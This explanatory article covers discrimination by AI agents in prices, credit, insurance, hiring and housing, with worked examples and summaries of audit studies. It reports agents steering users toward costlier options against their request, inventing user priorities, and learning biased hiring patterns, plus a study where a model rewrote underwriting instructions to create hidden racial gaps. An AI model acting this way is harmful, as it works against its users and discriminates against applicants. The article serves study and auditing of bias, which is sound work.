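# Discrimination and bias in AI agents' access to prices, credit, insurance, employment, housing and services

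## What counts as discrimination by an AI agent?

Discrimination by an AI agent is unequal treatment of people, on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability, that arises when the agent searches, recommends, prices or decides on somebody's behalf. An AI agent is a system built on a language model (a program that learned to produce text from vast amounts of writing) that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as search, email, forms or payments. A personal agent acts for a consumer, borrower, tenant or job applicant, while a firm's agent acts for a seller, lender, insurer, landlord or employer.

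Suppose that Ruth, who is 58 and uses a wheelchair, takes a job in a new city. She gives her personal agent access to her email and asks it to find a flat, contents insurance and a loan for the deposit. The letting company, the insurer and the lender also use agents to handle enquiries. Ruth can do worse than another tenant with the same income at several points. Her agent may never find some of the flats, or may find them and leave them out of its recommendations. The insurer's agent may quote her a higher price. The lender's agent may turn her down and give a vague or wrong reason. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice, a statement of its reasons. These must be accurate and specific whatever technology the lender uses, according to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection*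 (2024), issued jointly with other federal agencies.

Ruth would notice little of this, because she sees five flats and has no way of knowing about a sixth. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes a shopper in a similar position. The shopper's agent compares insurance policies, negotiates and buys one at a price the shopper is happy with, but the shopper cannot tell whether it was the best offer or whether the agent had an incentive to promote sponsored products.

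### Scores, chatbots and agents

A credit score comes from a statistical model with a narrow task. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents in finance for the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab, describes such models as generally static, meaning that the same inputs give the same output until the developers update the model with recent data. A chatbot samples its words from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time, but it responds only when prompted and leaves any action to the person who reads the reply. An agent breaks a goal into steps, looks up information it was not given, and acts on what it finds.

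This difference affects how people can test for discrimination. With a credit score, an investigator who has access to the model can change one input, hold the others fixed, and compare the results. An agent partly selects its own inputs, such as the emails it opens and the sites it searches, and its early steps limit the later ones. If Ruth's agent never finds a flat, a fair lender can't help her get it. Quick and colleagues warn that testing each component of an agent system in isolation may not show how the components behave together. They also note that people sometimes use the word "agent" for advice chatbots that cannot take any action, so the label on a product doesn't reliably indicate what it does.

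It is also not always obvious whom an agent works for. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, distinguishes between "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors, and "bring-your-own" agents, which the user controls and carries from site to site, LaMontagne reports. A platform presents its assistant as the customer's helper but has good reason to make it favour the platform's own products. A shopper who relies on one is using something close to a firm's agent as a personal agent. Platforms can also try to keep outside agents away. LaMontagne notes that in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon, after allegations that Perplexity had entered the site without permission.

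### What agents do at present

Ruth's story is somewhat ahead of current practice, which is easiest to see in shopping. Meta has a personal agent called Muse, and OpenAI announced a rival, "dots", in September 2026. Before the Black Friday weekend that November, 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping, according to a retail federation figure cited in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026). Few of them let it buy anything. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe handled over the same days a year earlier. Stripe's head of economic research called the technology three months old.

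Agents are also still rather bad at shopping. The card company Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. According to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for games. Because ordinary errors are this common, one bad result for one shopper is weak evidence of discrimination, and showing discrimination takes a pattern across many shoppers.

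Quick and colleagues found in 2025 that financial companies were already using agents, mostly for internal work such as fraud detection and compliance. Some were also considering them for lending and insurance applications, where agents could help people complete forms, organise their data, trigger the pricing model and communicate the decision. The systems vary considerably in how much they leave to human staff. Customers are warier than the firms. In an autumn 2025 survey of 4,073 US adults, reported in Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI*, 31% were at least somewhat comfortable with an agent switching their insurance plan, and only 15% with an agent deciding to apply for credit for them. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, describes most deployments in consumer markets as bounded, with limited authority over consumers'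 affairs and frequent escalation to a human.

A recruiter can now give an agent a brief and get back a shortlist, and the same system may prepare the messages to candidates, according to Onrec's *AI agents are entering recruitment. Where should human judgement begin?* (2026). *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (Human Resources Director, 2026) links employers' use of AI interviews to the surge in applications produced with AI's help. AI interviews are not necessarily bad for applicants, since Shahidi and colleagues cite research in which job seekers had better outcomes after an interview with an AI than after one with a human. They expect people to adopt agents early where they already hire intermediaries or use large matching platforms, because the stakes are high and there are many options. Their main examples are job search and property, and they also list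 insurance shopping.

### Treatment, impact and proxies

Many of the differences Ruth might meet are not discrimination in the legal sense. The law restricts unequal treatment based on certain traits, called protected characteristics. In US employment, these include race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 and over), disability and genetic information, according to the Justice Department and the other agencies. Protected characteristics differ in other markets and countries.

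If the letting company's agent reads that Ruth uses a wheelchair and for that reason tells her that the flat has gone, she has suffered disparate treatment, which means that a person or a system treated her worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate treatment doesn't require hostility, so a landlord who turns her away out of sincere worry about the stairs is also treating her worse because of her disability.

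Now suppose the agent requires every applicant to prove they have a full-time job. The rule does not mention disability, but it excludes a larger share of disabled people because they work part-time more often than others. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, and most of the argument in such cases is about the justification. The landlord has a legitimate interest in getting the rent, but the full-time rule is hard to defend if a part-time wage plus a pension would secure the rent just as well.

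A proxy is permitted information that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are correlated. The usual example is the postcode. An insurer's agent may never see an applicant's race, but in a city whose neighbourhoods are racially divided, the postcode can reveal a lot about it. The legal consequences depend on why the insurer uses postcodes. Using them to avoid customers of one race is disparate treatment, while using them because burglary rates differ between districts is a neutral rule that may or may not survive a challenge for disparate impact. Personal agents make the problem larger because an inbox contains many proxies. Ruth's inbox, for example, may hold hospital appointments, a church newsletter and messages from her sister in another language.

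### Dislike and prediction

Economists instead classify discrimination by its cause. In the 1950s, Gary Becker modelled discrimination that comes from dislike, as when a landlord gives up rent by leaving a flat empty rather than letting it to members of some group. In the early 1970s, Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow described statistical discrimination, which requires no dislike. The decision-maker knows too little about the individual and so relies on what is known, or believed, about the group.

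A little arithmetic shows how this works. Say that a lender wants to know how reliable applicants are, on a scale from 0 to 100, and has only an imperfect reading for each of them. The lender's best guess lies somewhere between the reading and the average for the applicant's group:

estimate = w × reading + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and is higher the more trustworthy the reading. Suppose w = 0.6 and two groups have averages of 70 and 60 (all these figures are invented). Two applicants who both have a reading of 80 then get estimates of 76 and 72, and the four-point difference comes entirely from their groups. Estimates can differ even when the groups have equal averages. If one group has short credit histories, its readings are less trustworthy, and w might be 0.3 for its members. With both averages at 70, a reading of 80 then gives an estimate of 73 for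 an applicant from that group and 76 for an applicant from the other.

This is disparate treatment if the group is protected, even if a lender finds it rational. Even accurate averages generally don't excuse marking Ruth down because she is a woman, and the averages may be inaccurate.

It is less clear how the distinction applies to software. Becker's account is hard to apply to a language model, which collects no rent and so has none to give up. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), an experimental study of personal agents, does not assume that an agent has intentions and measures only how the agent's recommendations change with what it can read about the user. This seems the right approach. The economists' distinction still has one use, in identifying the cause of a gap. A gap that comes from prediction should shrink as the agent gets better information about the individual.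 If it stays the same when the information is complete, it has another cause, perhaps a hostility that the model picked up from human writing.

### Different prices and different recommendations

Personalised pricing means charging people different prices for the same thing based on data about them. Critics call it surveillance pricing. A fare that rises for everybody on a Friday is not personalised. With steering, each option's price stays the same, but different people see or hear about different options.

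In an example of steering from Priyanshu and colleagues, a user asks for the most affordable fare to Chicago. An agent that knows nothing about the user returns a $91 economy ticket. With access to the user's inbox, it finds three emails about finance and recommends a $601 business-class seat, even though the $91 ticket is still available. No seller had any part in this. Whether steering harms the user depends on the request. Somebody who says only that they have a meeting in Chicago might be glad of a better seat, so Priyanshu and colleagues do not treat a gap between richer and poorer users as harmful in itself. But an agent that recommends a more expensive seat to a user who asked for the cheapest is working against that user. Agents can also steer users towards cheaper options, as when an agent concludes that Ruth is short of money and shows her only the insurance with the least cover.

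Most differences in price are legal. Cinemas give discounts to students, and motor insurers charge more to drivers who crash repeatedly. Pricing by wealth is generally legal too, because wealth is usually not a protected characteristic. But charging a borrower more because of race, or refusing a mortgage because of sex, is generally unlawful. For some traits, the law depends on the market. An employer may not reject an applicant for being 58, for example, while many insurers may take age into account. Wealth is also correlated with race, sex, age and disability, so a rule based on wealth can have the effect of discriminating by those traits. Consumer Reports observes that the United States has no broad prohibition on algorithmic price discrimination in financial services. Someone who objects to a price therefore usually has to show a link to a protected characteristic, or some deception.

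The argument against a stricter law is that price differences let companies serve people whom a single price would exclude. Suppose a broadband company has a monthly cost of $10 per customer, and ten households would pay up to $50 a month while ten poorer ones would pay up to $20. If the company must charge everyone the same price, it will choose $50 and make a profit of $400, because charging $20 would make only $200. The poorer households would then go without broadband. If it can charge two prices, it will serve all twenty households and make $500, and the richer ones will pay no more than before.

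With different numbers, the same example becomes a case against price discrimination. Suppose the first ten households are willing to pay $28 because no other company serves their street. If the company had to set a single price, it would choose $20, because twenty customers at $20 yield a profit of $200 and ten at $28 yield only $180. If it can tell the households apart, it charges the first ten $28 and the rest $20. No additional household gets a connection, and the people with the fewest alternatives pay $8 a month more.

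Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different markets. Which one applies depends on whether a single price would have excluded anyone, and whether those who pay more do so because they are rich or because they have no alternative. Customers who see only their own price cannot tell, which is a large part of the critics' objection. Consumer Reports points to its investigations of the grocery companies Instacart and Kroger, where opaque systems could leave shoppers unknowingly paying more than others. In its survey, 37% of people who had encountered personalised pricing in financial services reported a generally positive experience and 36% a negative one.

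Personal agents could make buyers harder to exploit by checking every supplier. The CMA thinks this could help households that have little time or confidence to shop around and tend to get poor deals now. It also warns that an agent may steer people towards products that earn a business more but suit the buyer less.

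## How does bias enter an agent's decisions?

Bias can enter at any step when AI agents handle a request. Suppose Ruth asks her agent to find a flat near her new office, with no steps, for under $1,500 a month. The language model inside the agent reads her request and looks through her inbox and its notes from earlier conversations. It then picks some listing sites, compares what they show and sends an enquiry to a letting company. The company's agent reads the enquiry, scores Ruth as a tenant and replies.

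The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Researchers have tested how memory and website ranking affect agents, but only in simulated offices and shops. The evidence on dialect, names and later training comes from single answers by a language model, so applying it to agents is an inference, though a fairly safe one. For an agent's choice of sites to search, the closest evidence about groups of people comes from older systems.

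### Associations learned from text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in human writing. If that writing mentions one group alongside crime or laziness more often than another group, the model's predictions will reflect that difference, even though nobody wrote a rule about the group.

Dialect can reveal a model's racial associations even when a message doesn't mention race. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) compared how models judged the writers of texts in African American English and in standard American English. The models associated writers of African American English with worse traits, and the dialect also affected the models' decisions about people. These hidden associations did not match the models' open statements about African Americans.

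*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard-English translation. The models rated every text from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, and they rated the dialect versions lower on intelligence, politeness and articulation, and higher on aggression. The gap widened when a model rated the two versions side by side, and widened again when the prompt named the dialect. An agent that draws up a shortlist also compares people with each other, so a firm that tests its agent on one applicant at a time may underestimate the bias.

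The pattern also appears outside American English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui et al., 2025) found significant bias in all but 3 of the 120 combinations tested. But the models also associated dialect speakers with friendliness, as people generally do. This looks more like copying human opinions, including favorable ones, than general hostility.

None of these experiments involved an agent with tools. If the results carry over to such agents, Ruth's own agent might help her by drafting her enquiry in standard English. That would hide her dialect from the letting company, though her agent would still read it.

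### Training after the text

After the first stage, developers train the model further on example answers and on ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions and avoids offensive output. This post-training can weaken an association, reverse it or create a new one.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, observed each of these effects in a single experiment. They compared ten open models before and after post-training, having each version choose which of two applicants to interview, across 76 occupations. In Google's Gemma 3, a penalty of 7.1 percentage points for applicants with distinctively Black names shrank to 0.2 after post-training. In IBM's Granite 4, a 6.5-point penalty became a 1-point advantage. But Granite 4 treated older and younger applicants alike before post-training and picked older ones 10 points less often afterwards. Eight of the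 ten models moved against older applicants, and the average shift across all ten was 3.6 points.

Tests of intermediate versions of another model, Olmo 3, suggest that the age penalty arose when the model was trained on example answers. That stage also improved how well the model matched applicants to jobs more than any other stage did, so a developer can't simply drop it. Developers may have missed the age penalty because most earlier audits of hiring by language models looked at race and gender, though this is a guess. Hiring bias has also changed from one generation of models to the next, so results for one model don't reliably predict bias in its successor.

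### Fair decisions from a model that still tracks race

Post-training can remove a gap from a model's decisions without removing the association behind it. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested this in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* by having Gemma 3 approve or refuse 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, with one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The two decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favoring the White name and 10 the Black name, so the model passes by the usual standard of a paired audit.

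They then looked inside it. A language model processes text through a stack of layers (48 in this one), and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers that represents what it has read. For each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann computed the average difference between the two versions of an application:

μ = average of (numbers for the Black-name version − numbers for the White-name version)

The size of μ grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last, just before the decision. The difference was much smaller when both names in a pair came from the same racial group, so the model was encoding something about race.

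Such a signal might be idle. To find out, they intervened, adding a multiple of μ to the model's internal numbers while it processed an application:

new numbers = old numbers + α × μ

Researchers took 32 applications with White names that the model had approved and shifted its activations in layers 18 to 24 towards the Black-name pattern, with α at 40. Nearly all the approvals became refusals. The opposite shift rarely turned refusals of applications with Black names into approvals. A second model, Qwen2.5, also made fair decisions and had a growing internal signal, but shifting its activations worked best on applications with Black names. The signal also grew in a third model, Llama 3.1, but shifting its activations made the output incoherent.

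This is weaker evidence of bias than the paper's title suggests. Recognising that a name is common among Black Americans is not in itself unfair. The push was also very large, because μ is about 1% of the size of the numbers it is added to, so forty times μ is about 40% of their size. Nothing an applicant writes could directly have that effect. The control test, which used pairs of names from the same group, flipped far fewer decisions, but its μ was smaller, so the same α gave a weaker push.

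In a further experiment, which matters more in practice, Tripathy and Buckmann had another model repeatedly rewrite the underwriting instructions in search of a racial gap in approvals. None of the resulting instructions mentioned race. Under the most effective set, which included an instruction to consider the applicant's name, the underwriting model approved 37.6% of applicants with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names. Under another set, which referred only to "professional pedigree" and similar criteria, the approval rates were still 15.6% and 7.8%.

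A test of outputs alone therefore shows only how the model behaves under the instructions used in the test. Every firm writes its own instructions for its agent, and the agent adds text from memory and the web as it works, so a model that gave fair results in the laboratory may not give them in use. Tripathy and Buckmann recommend examining models' internals as well as their decisions, but a lender that rents a closed model can't do that. It can repeat the output test with its own instructions, and again whenever it changes them.

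### Names, districts and inboxes

If the letting company's agent relies on a proxy such as the postcode, the gap between groups can be large. Say that 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in district 1, and everybody else lives in district 2. A rule that never sees the group approves 90% of applicants from district 1 and 60% from district 2 (these figures are invented). The approval rates for the groups are then:

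group A: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

group B: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

The 18-point gap is the 60-point difference in where the groups live multiplied by the 30-point difference in how the rule treats the districts. If either difference were zero, there would be no gap. Withholding group membership doesn't change the gap, because the rule never used it. If tenants in district 2 miss more rent, as the company may argue, that could legally justify the gap but wouldn't remove it. The same arithmetic applies to neighbourhoods in mortgage lending.

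Proxies are more revealing in combination. If the two groups are the same size, an address in district 1 makes it 80% likely that a person belongs to group A. Now add a second clue that is just as strong and, within each group, unrelated to the address. The probability becomes

(0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 94%

and a third clue of the same kind raises it to 98%. If a cautious developer then hides the postcode from the agent, the other two clues still give 94%.

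Proxies were a problem in credit scoring and insurance long before language models, which added the ability to find them in ordinary prose. There is direct evidence that agents act on these proxies, at least for wealth. The agent in Priyanshu and colleagues' experiment recommended a more expensive flight after reading emails about finance.

### Memory and search

Many agents keep notes between conversations and retrieve them when they seem relevant. This saves Ruth from repeating herself, but it also lets past choices influence later ones.

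Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, traced bias through a recruitment agent they built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. They gave each of 1,000 simulated recruiters a history of shortlisted candidates. For each vacancy, the agent could rewrite the recruiter's request based on that history, search a pool of biographies and re-rank the top twenty. The rewritten request mentioned a gender preference in 60.5% of cases, before the agent had searched for any candidates.

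Gharat and colleagues isolated the effect of re-ranking by supplying ten men and ten women for each vacancy. They calculated the share of a recruiter's attention that each gender would get, assuming that attention to a candidate at rank r is proportional to 1/log₂(r + 1), so first place gets twice as much as third. Even with equal numbers of men and women, re-ranking raised the men's share from 53% to 58% when the history favoured a man, and lowered it from 52% to 40% when the history favoured a woman.

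Removing explicit gender markers from the histories and biographies nearly stopped these shifts, but some unfairness remained, partly because words such as "actress" and "husband" were not removed. Gharat and colleagues also report that memory made the agent more useful, as measured by how closely its lists resembled the recruiters' earlier shortlists. This measure is awkward because an agent that reproduced a recruiter's past prejudice would also score as more useful.

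Small disparities at successive steps also compound, even if each might look tolerable when tested separately. If one group's candidates pass each of five steps at 95% of another group's rate, they pass all five at about 77% of that group's rate (0.95⁵).

Prejudice in a user's passing remarks can also affect an agent's decisions through its memory. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, connected six models to three memory systems and simulated 100 exchanges with a user. In some runs, up to 30% of the user's questions included a biased story, such as one blaming a setback at work on some group. Every 20 exchanges, the model scored otherwise identical people from different groups on a scale from 0 to 100, for purposes such as salary or credit. At the highest rate of biased questions, the spread between the groups' average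 scores grew by 5.65 points over 80 exchanges with DeepSeek-V3.1 and one of the memory systems, but by only 0.72 with Claude Haiku 3 and the same system. Closed models were mostly more stable than open ones, although the smallest open model was also stable, perhaps because it used its memory less in general.

Bias about one trait often spread to others. After a run with biased remarks of a single kind, scores became less equal in about 70% of the unrelated areas that Ma and colleagues checked, compared with the roughly 50% expected from random drift. Remarks about age were an exception and tended to reduce the other biases.

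A program generated these remarks, and they were frequent, so the experiment shows what can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. The route is still plausible, and *Memories that Discriminate*, a study of a hiring agent, warns that a model's safeguards may miss a biased reading of a memory when the memory contains no openly stereotypical phrase. Memory can affect the user as well as the people the user asks about. In *The Personalization Trap*, 15 models interpreted the same emotional situations with different user profiles in memory. Several of the best models read the situations more accurately when the profile described somebody from an advantaged background.

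The agent must also decide where to look, and it might skip, for example, the housing association with most of the step-free flats. Such choices may disadvantage particular groups, although this is an inference. The closest precedent is online job advertising, where older studies found that automated systems were more likely to show an advertisement to some groups than to others.

### The goal

How much bias enters an agent's decisions depends heavily on the goal it is given. If a letting company asks for "the tenant least likely to cause trouble", its agent has reason to use any clue that might predict trouble, including proxies for protected traits. Finding "a tenant who can afford the rent" is a narrower goal, which the agent can judge mostly from evidence of income.

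Irrelevant words in an agent's instructions can affect what it does. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents (2026)* reports that agents carried out tasks less reliably when their instructions gave them a demographic persona unrelated to the task, at times in ways that mirrored human stereotypes. This shows that demographic cues can affect an agent's actions as well as its prose. It isn't evidence that agents serve some customers worse, because the persona described the agent, not a customer.

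Personal agents can also misread a goal more innocently, by giving more weight to whichever preference the user mentions first. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a shopping request with two equally important preferences, such as a light laptop with a long battery life, and varied only their order. The agent bought the best product it had looked at on one preference in 45 of 50 attempts when that preference came first, and favoured the other in 41 of 50 when the order was reversed. Some agents explained that the user wanted to prioritise the first item, though the user had never said so. So if Ruth mentions the rent before the steps, she may get a cheaper flat with a worse entrance. It is unknown whether some groups of people lose more from this because of how they tend to phrase requests.

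### The website's ranking and labels

A listing site puts the flats in order before Ruth's agent sees them. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied how much position affects an agent's choice. They built a mock shop called ACES that shows eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. All three models they tested favoured the top row, but the models differed on columns, with GPT-4.1 preferring the left and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it.

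To estimate the effect of labels, Allouah and colleagues used a standard model of choice, in which each product has a score U and

chance of choosing product j = exp(Uⱼ) ÷ [exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)]

An "Overall Pick" label from the shop multiplied the odds that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product by about 2.9, which raises a 10% chance to 24%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same label raised a 10% chance to 43%. A "Sponsored" label slightly lowered the chance, from 10% to about 8 or 9%.

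Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Replacing the web page with a plain list of data also made little difference, so the page's appearance can't be the whole explanation. These models are from 2025, and a single update can change such preferences. One update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

CAVEAT is newer and closer to real shopping. Li and colleagues built nine simulated marketplaces where agents search, compare and pay, and where exactly one product best fits each request. They ran each task twice with the same products and prices, once with a neutral layout and once with eight common commercial practices, including paid placement, rankings that favour certain products, and charges that appear only late in the purchase. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of neutral runs and 17.3%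 of runs with the commercial practices.

Agents mostly failed by stopping their search too soon. In one test, agents looked at a mediocre product in 45 of 60 attempts but never bought it. After the researchers moved it into a sponsored slot near the top, agents looked at it every time and bought it 48 times. In a larger shop with 88 pages of results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the best product in 90% of neutral runs. With the commercial practices switched on, it stopped on the first page in all 50 attempts and never found the best product.

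ACES found that a sponsored label makes agents less likely to choose a product, while CAVEAT found that a sponsored slot increases sales. Both can be true because a seller who pays for sponsorship gets a better position along with the label. For every model in ACES, being in the top row raised a product's chance of being chosen by more than the label lowered it.

ACES and CAVEAT do not show differences between groups of users, because neither simulation varied who the user was. They show that an agent tends to favour whatever a website puts first. If a listing site ranked flats differently for people it took to be disabled or foreign, Ruth's agent would probably not correct for it, but neither simulation has shown this. People who can only afford a weaker agent could also get worse results. In CAVEAT's general shop, with the commercial practices on, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best product 51.7%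 of the time with little reasoning and 90.0% with a lot, while the weakest model in its family never chose it.

### The final action

The letting company's agent eventually has to offer a viewing, ask for more documents, or decline, and this turns small differences in its estimates into large differences in outcome. In the earlier lending example, two applicants with the same reading got estimates of 76 and 72 because of their groups. If the lender approves everybody above 75, the first applicant gets a loan and the second is refused. If a chatbot gave the same estimates to a person who then made the decision, that person could notice how close they were.

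Asking a model about its views is a poor way to predict its decisions. *Actions Speak Louder than Words (2025)* compares models' answers to direct questions with the decisions of simulated agents with different social backgrounds, and argues that the decisions reveal biases that don't appear in the answers. Hofmann and colleagues found a similar mismatch with dialect. A letting company therefore learns very little if its agent says it doesn't discriminate.

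### Feedback loops

Some agents also learn from the results of their actions, and can form stereotypes that were not in their training text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had models play a hiring game that psychologists designed for people. In each of 40 rounds, the player fills a job with a candidate from one of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, then learns whether the hire succeeded. Every candidate actually has a 90% chance of success in every job.

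The fair approach would be to spread each group evenly across the four types of job. Wu and colleagues measured how far players departed from this on a scale from 0, for a perfectly even spread, to 2, where each group gets only one type of job. Random hiring scored 0.25, because 40 rounds are too few for a perfectly even spread. Human players scored 0.84. The leading models of the time averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models scored higher than their predecessors. Which group ended up in which job varied from game to game, so the stereotypes can't simply have come from the models' training.

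The bias comes from too little exploration. If a Tufa succeeds as a doctor, the model hires another Tufa as a doctor. That will probably work too, so the model never gets evidence that a Weki would have done just as well. The mistake doesn't show up in the results, because segregated hiring succeeds exactly as often as any other policy. Making the models' choices more random barely helped. The most reliable remedy was to make diversity an explicit part of the goal.

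The game gave the models a long series of decisions but no tools, so it was not quite a test of agents. Real markets are worse in one respect, because a lender that refuses somebody never learns whether they would have repaid, and so gets no evidence that its belief about a group is mistaken. Predictive policing is the best-known older case. Officers go where past records show crime, find more of it there because they are looking, and so add to the records that will send them back. An AI letting agent that updates its notes after each tenancy could reinforce its own mistakes in the same way, though this is an inference.

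### The same refusal everywhere

Suppose ten employers each turn down half of their applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, a person who applies to all ten has about one chance in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) of being refused by all of them. If all ten use the same model, and it always gives the same answer for the same applicant, the chance is one in two. Each employer still turns down half of its applicants, but all ten turn down the same half. Economists and computer scientists call this reliance on one model monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

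Different models can still shut out the same applicants. Bone and colleagues tested ten models, all from different companies, and counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of them would choose the rival more often than not. Post-training raised the share of applicants shut out from 5.6% to 17.3%. The main reason was not prejudice but that post-training made the models better at judging who fitted the job, so they agreed more often about who was a poor match.

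Shut-out rates also differed by group. Among the post-trained models, an average of 20.1% of older applicants were shut out, against 14.5% of younger ones, and the rates for particular combinations of race, gender and age ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. The applications were otherwise the same, so the age gap comes from the models. Human employers are biased too, but less uniformly. In a large field experiment that Bone and colleagues cite, US employers called back Black applicants 2.1% less often than White ones, but the gap varied widely between firms, so an applicant had some chance of finding a fairer one.

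The exact percentages may not carry over to real hiring. Bone and colleagues used fairly small open models and short profiles instead of full CVs. All ten models also compared each applicant with the same rival, whereas real employers have different pools of applicants, so somebody who loses to a strong rival at one firm may face a weaker one at the next. But the basic problem does not depend on those details, and no single employer can detect it by testing its own agent. Bone and colleagues therefore want regulators to run standard audits that measure how closely different firms' biases match.

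## How is discrimination by an agent measured?

Investigators measure discrimination by an agent with paired audits. They submit two cases that are identical except for one signal, such as a name or a mention of a wheelchair, and compare the outcomes. A single refusal is not enough evidence. If the letting company's agent turns Ruth down, her wheelchair may have been the reason, or the flat may already have been taken. Comparing all the disabled applicants with all the others doesn't isolate the effect of disability either, because the two groups may also differ in income or references. Economists developed paired audits to test human employers, and their results give a baseline for judging software.

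### Fictitious job applicants

Some early audits of employers sent pairs of actors to interviews. Even carefully matched actors were never quite alike, and they knew the study's purpose, which may have affected how they behaved. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided both problems by sending only résumés. They answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually with four invented résumés each, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly gave one résumé of each quality a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively White one, such as Emily Walsh.

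Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. The names were assigned to the résumés at random, so they must have caused the 3.2-percentage-point gap. An applicant with a White name needed about 10 applications to get a callback, and one with a Black name needed about 15.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, sending about 84,000 applications in pairs to 108 of the largest US employers. The employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. This gap of 2.1 percentage points is about 9% of the contact rate for Black names, compared with 50% in the older study. The two studies' gaps are much closer in percentage points than in relative terms, so a gap is hard to interpret without the underlying contact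 rates.

Averages can also hide discrimination. Kline and colleagues found almost no average difference in how often firms contacted male and female applicants, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. For race, the fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. An audit that pools results from several AI agents could likewise show no gap because opposite gaps cancel out.

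### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose an investigator sends the letting company's agent 1,000 pairs of enquiries, identical except that one version mentions a wheelchair (all these figures are invented). The agent offers a viewing to both versions in 500 pairs and to neither in 440. In 40 pairs it offers one only to the version without the wheelchair, and in 20 only to the version with it. Call these last two numbers b and c, and the total number of pairs n. Then

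gap = (b − c) ÷ n = (40 − 20) ÷ 1,000 = 2 percentage points

This could be luck. If the wheelchair made no difference, each of the 60 pairs with different outcomes would be like a coin toss, and they would usually split close to 30–30. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even:

statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (|40 − 20| − 1)² ÷ 60 ≈ 6.0

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference regardless of its direction, and subtracting 1 is a small correction for the fact that pairs are counted in whole numbers. If the wheelchair had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 6.0 is fairly good evidence that it had one.

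Real results vary widely on this scale. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, employers favoured the White names in 111 advertisements and the Black names in 46, which gives a statistic of about 26. An advertisement that received four résumés isn't exactly a pair, but the same logic applies. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test had a split of 12 to 10, which gives a statistic of about 0.05.

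The statistic depends on the number of pairs tested, so it doesn't measure how large a gap is. If the invented audit had used only 250 pairs and found a split of 10 to 5, the gap would still be 2 points, but the statistic would be about 1.1. A firm that runs a small audit and finds "no significant difference" may have tested too few pairs to detect one.

### The four-fifths rule

A paired audit detects disparate treatment, but it can miss disparate impact. In the earlier example of two districts, the rule used only the address, so swapping the name on an application would not change the decision. To find disparate impact, an investigator has to compare outcomes for whole groups.

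The best-known measure is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, a group's selection rate is divided by that of the group with the highest rate, and a result below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact. In the two-district example, the approval rates of 66% and 84% give a ratio of 0.79, just below 0.8. The rule is for employment, so applying it to tenants is only an illustration.

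| Test | Favoured group | Other group | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan, callbacks | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 points | 0.67 |
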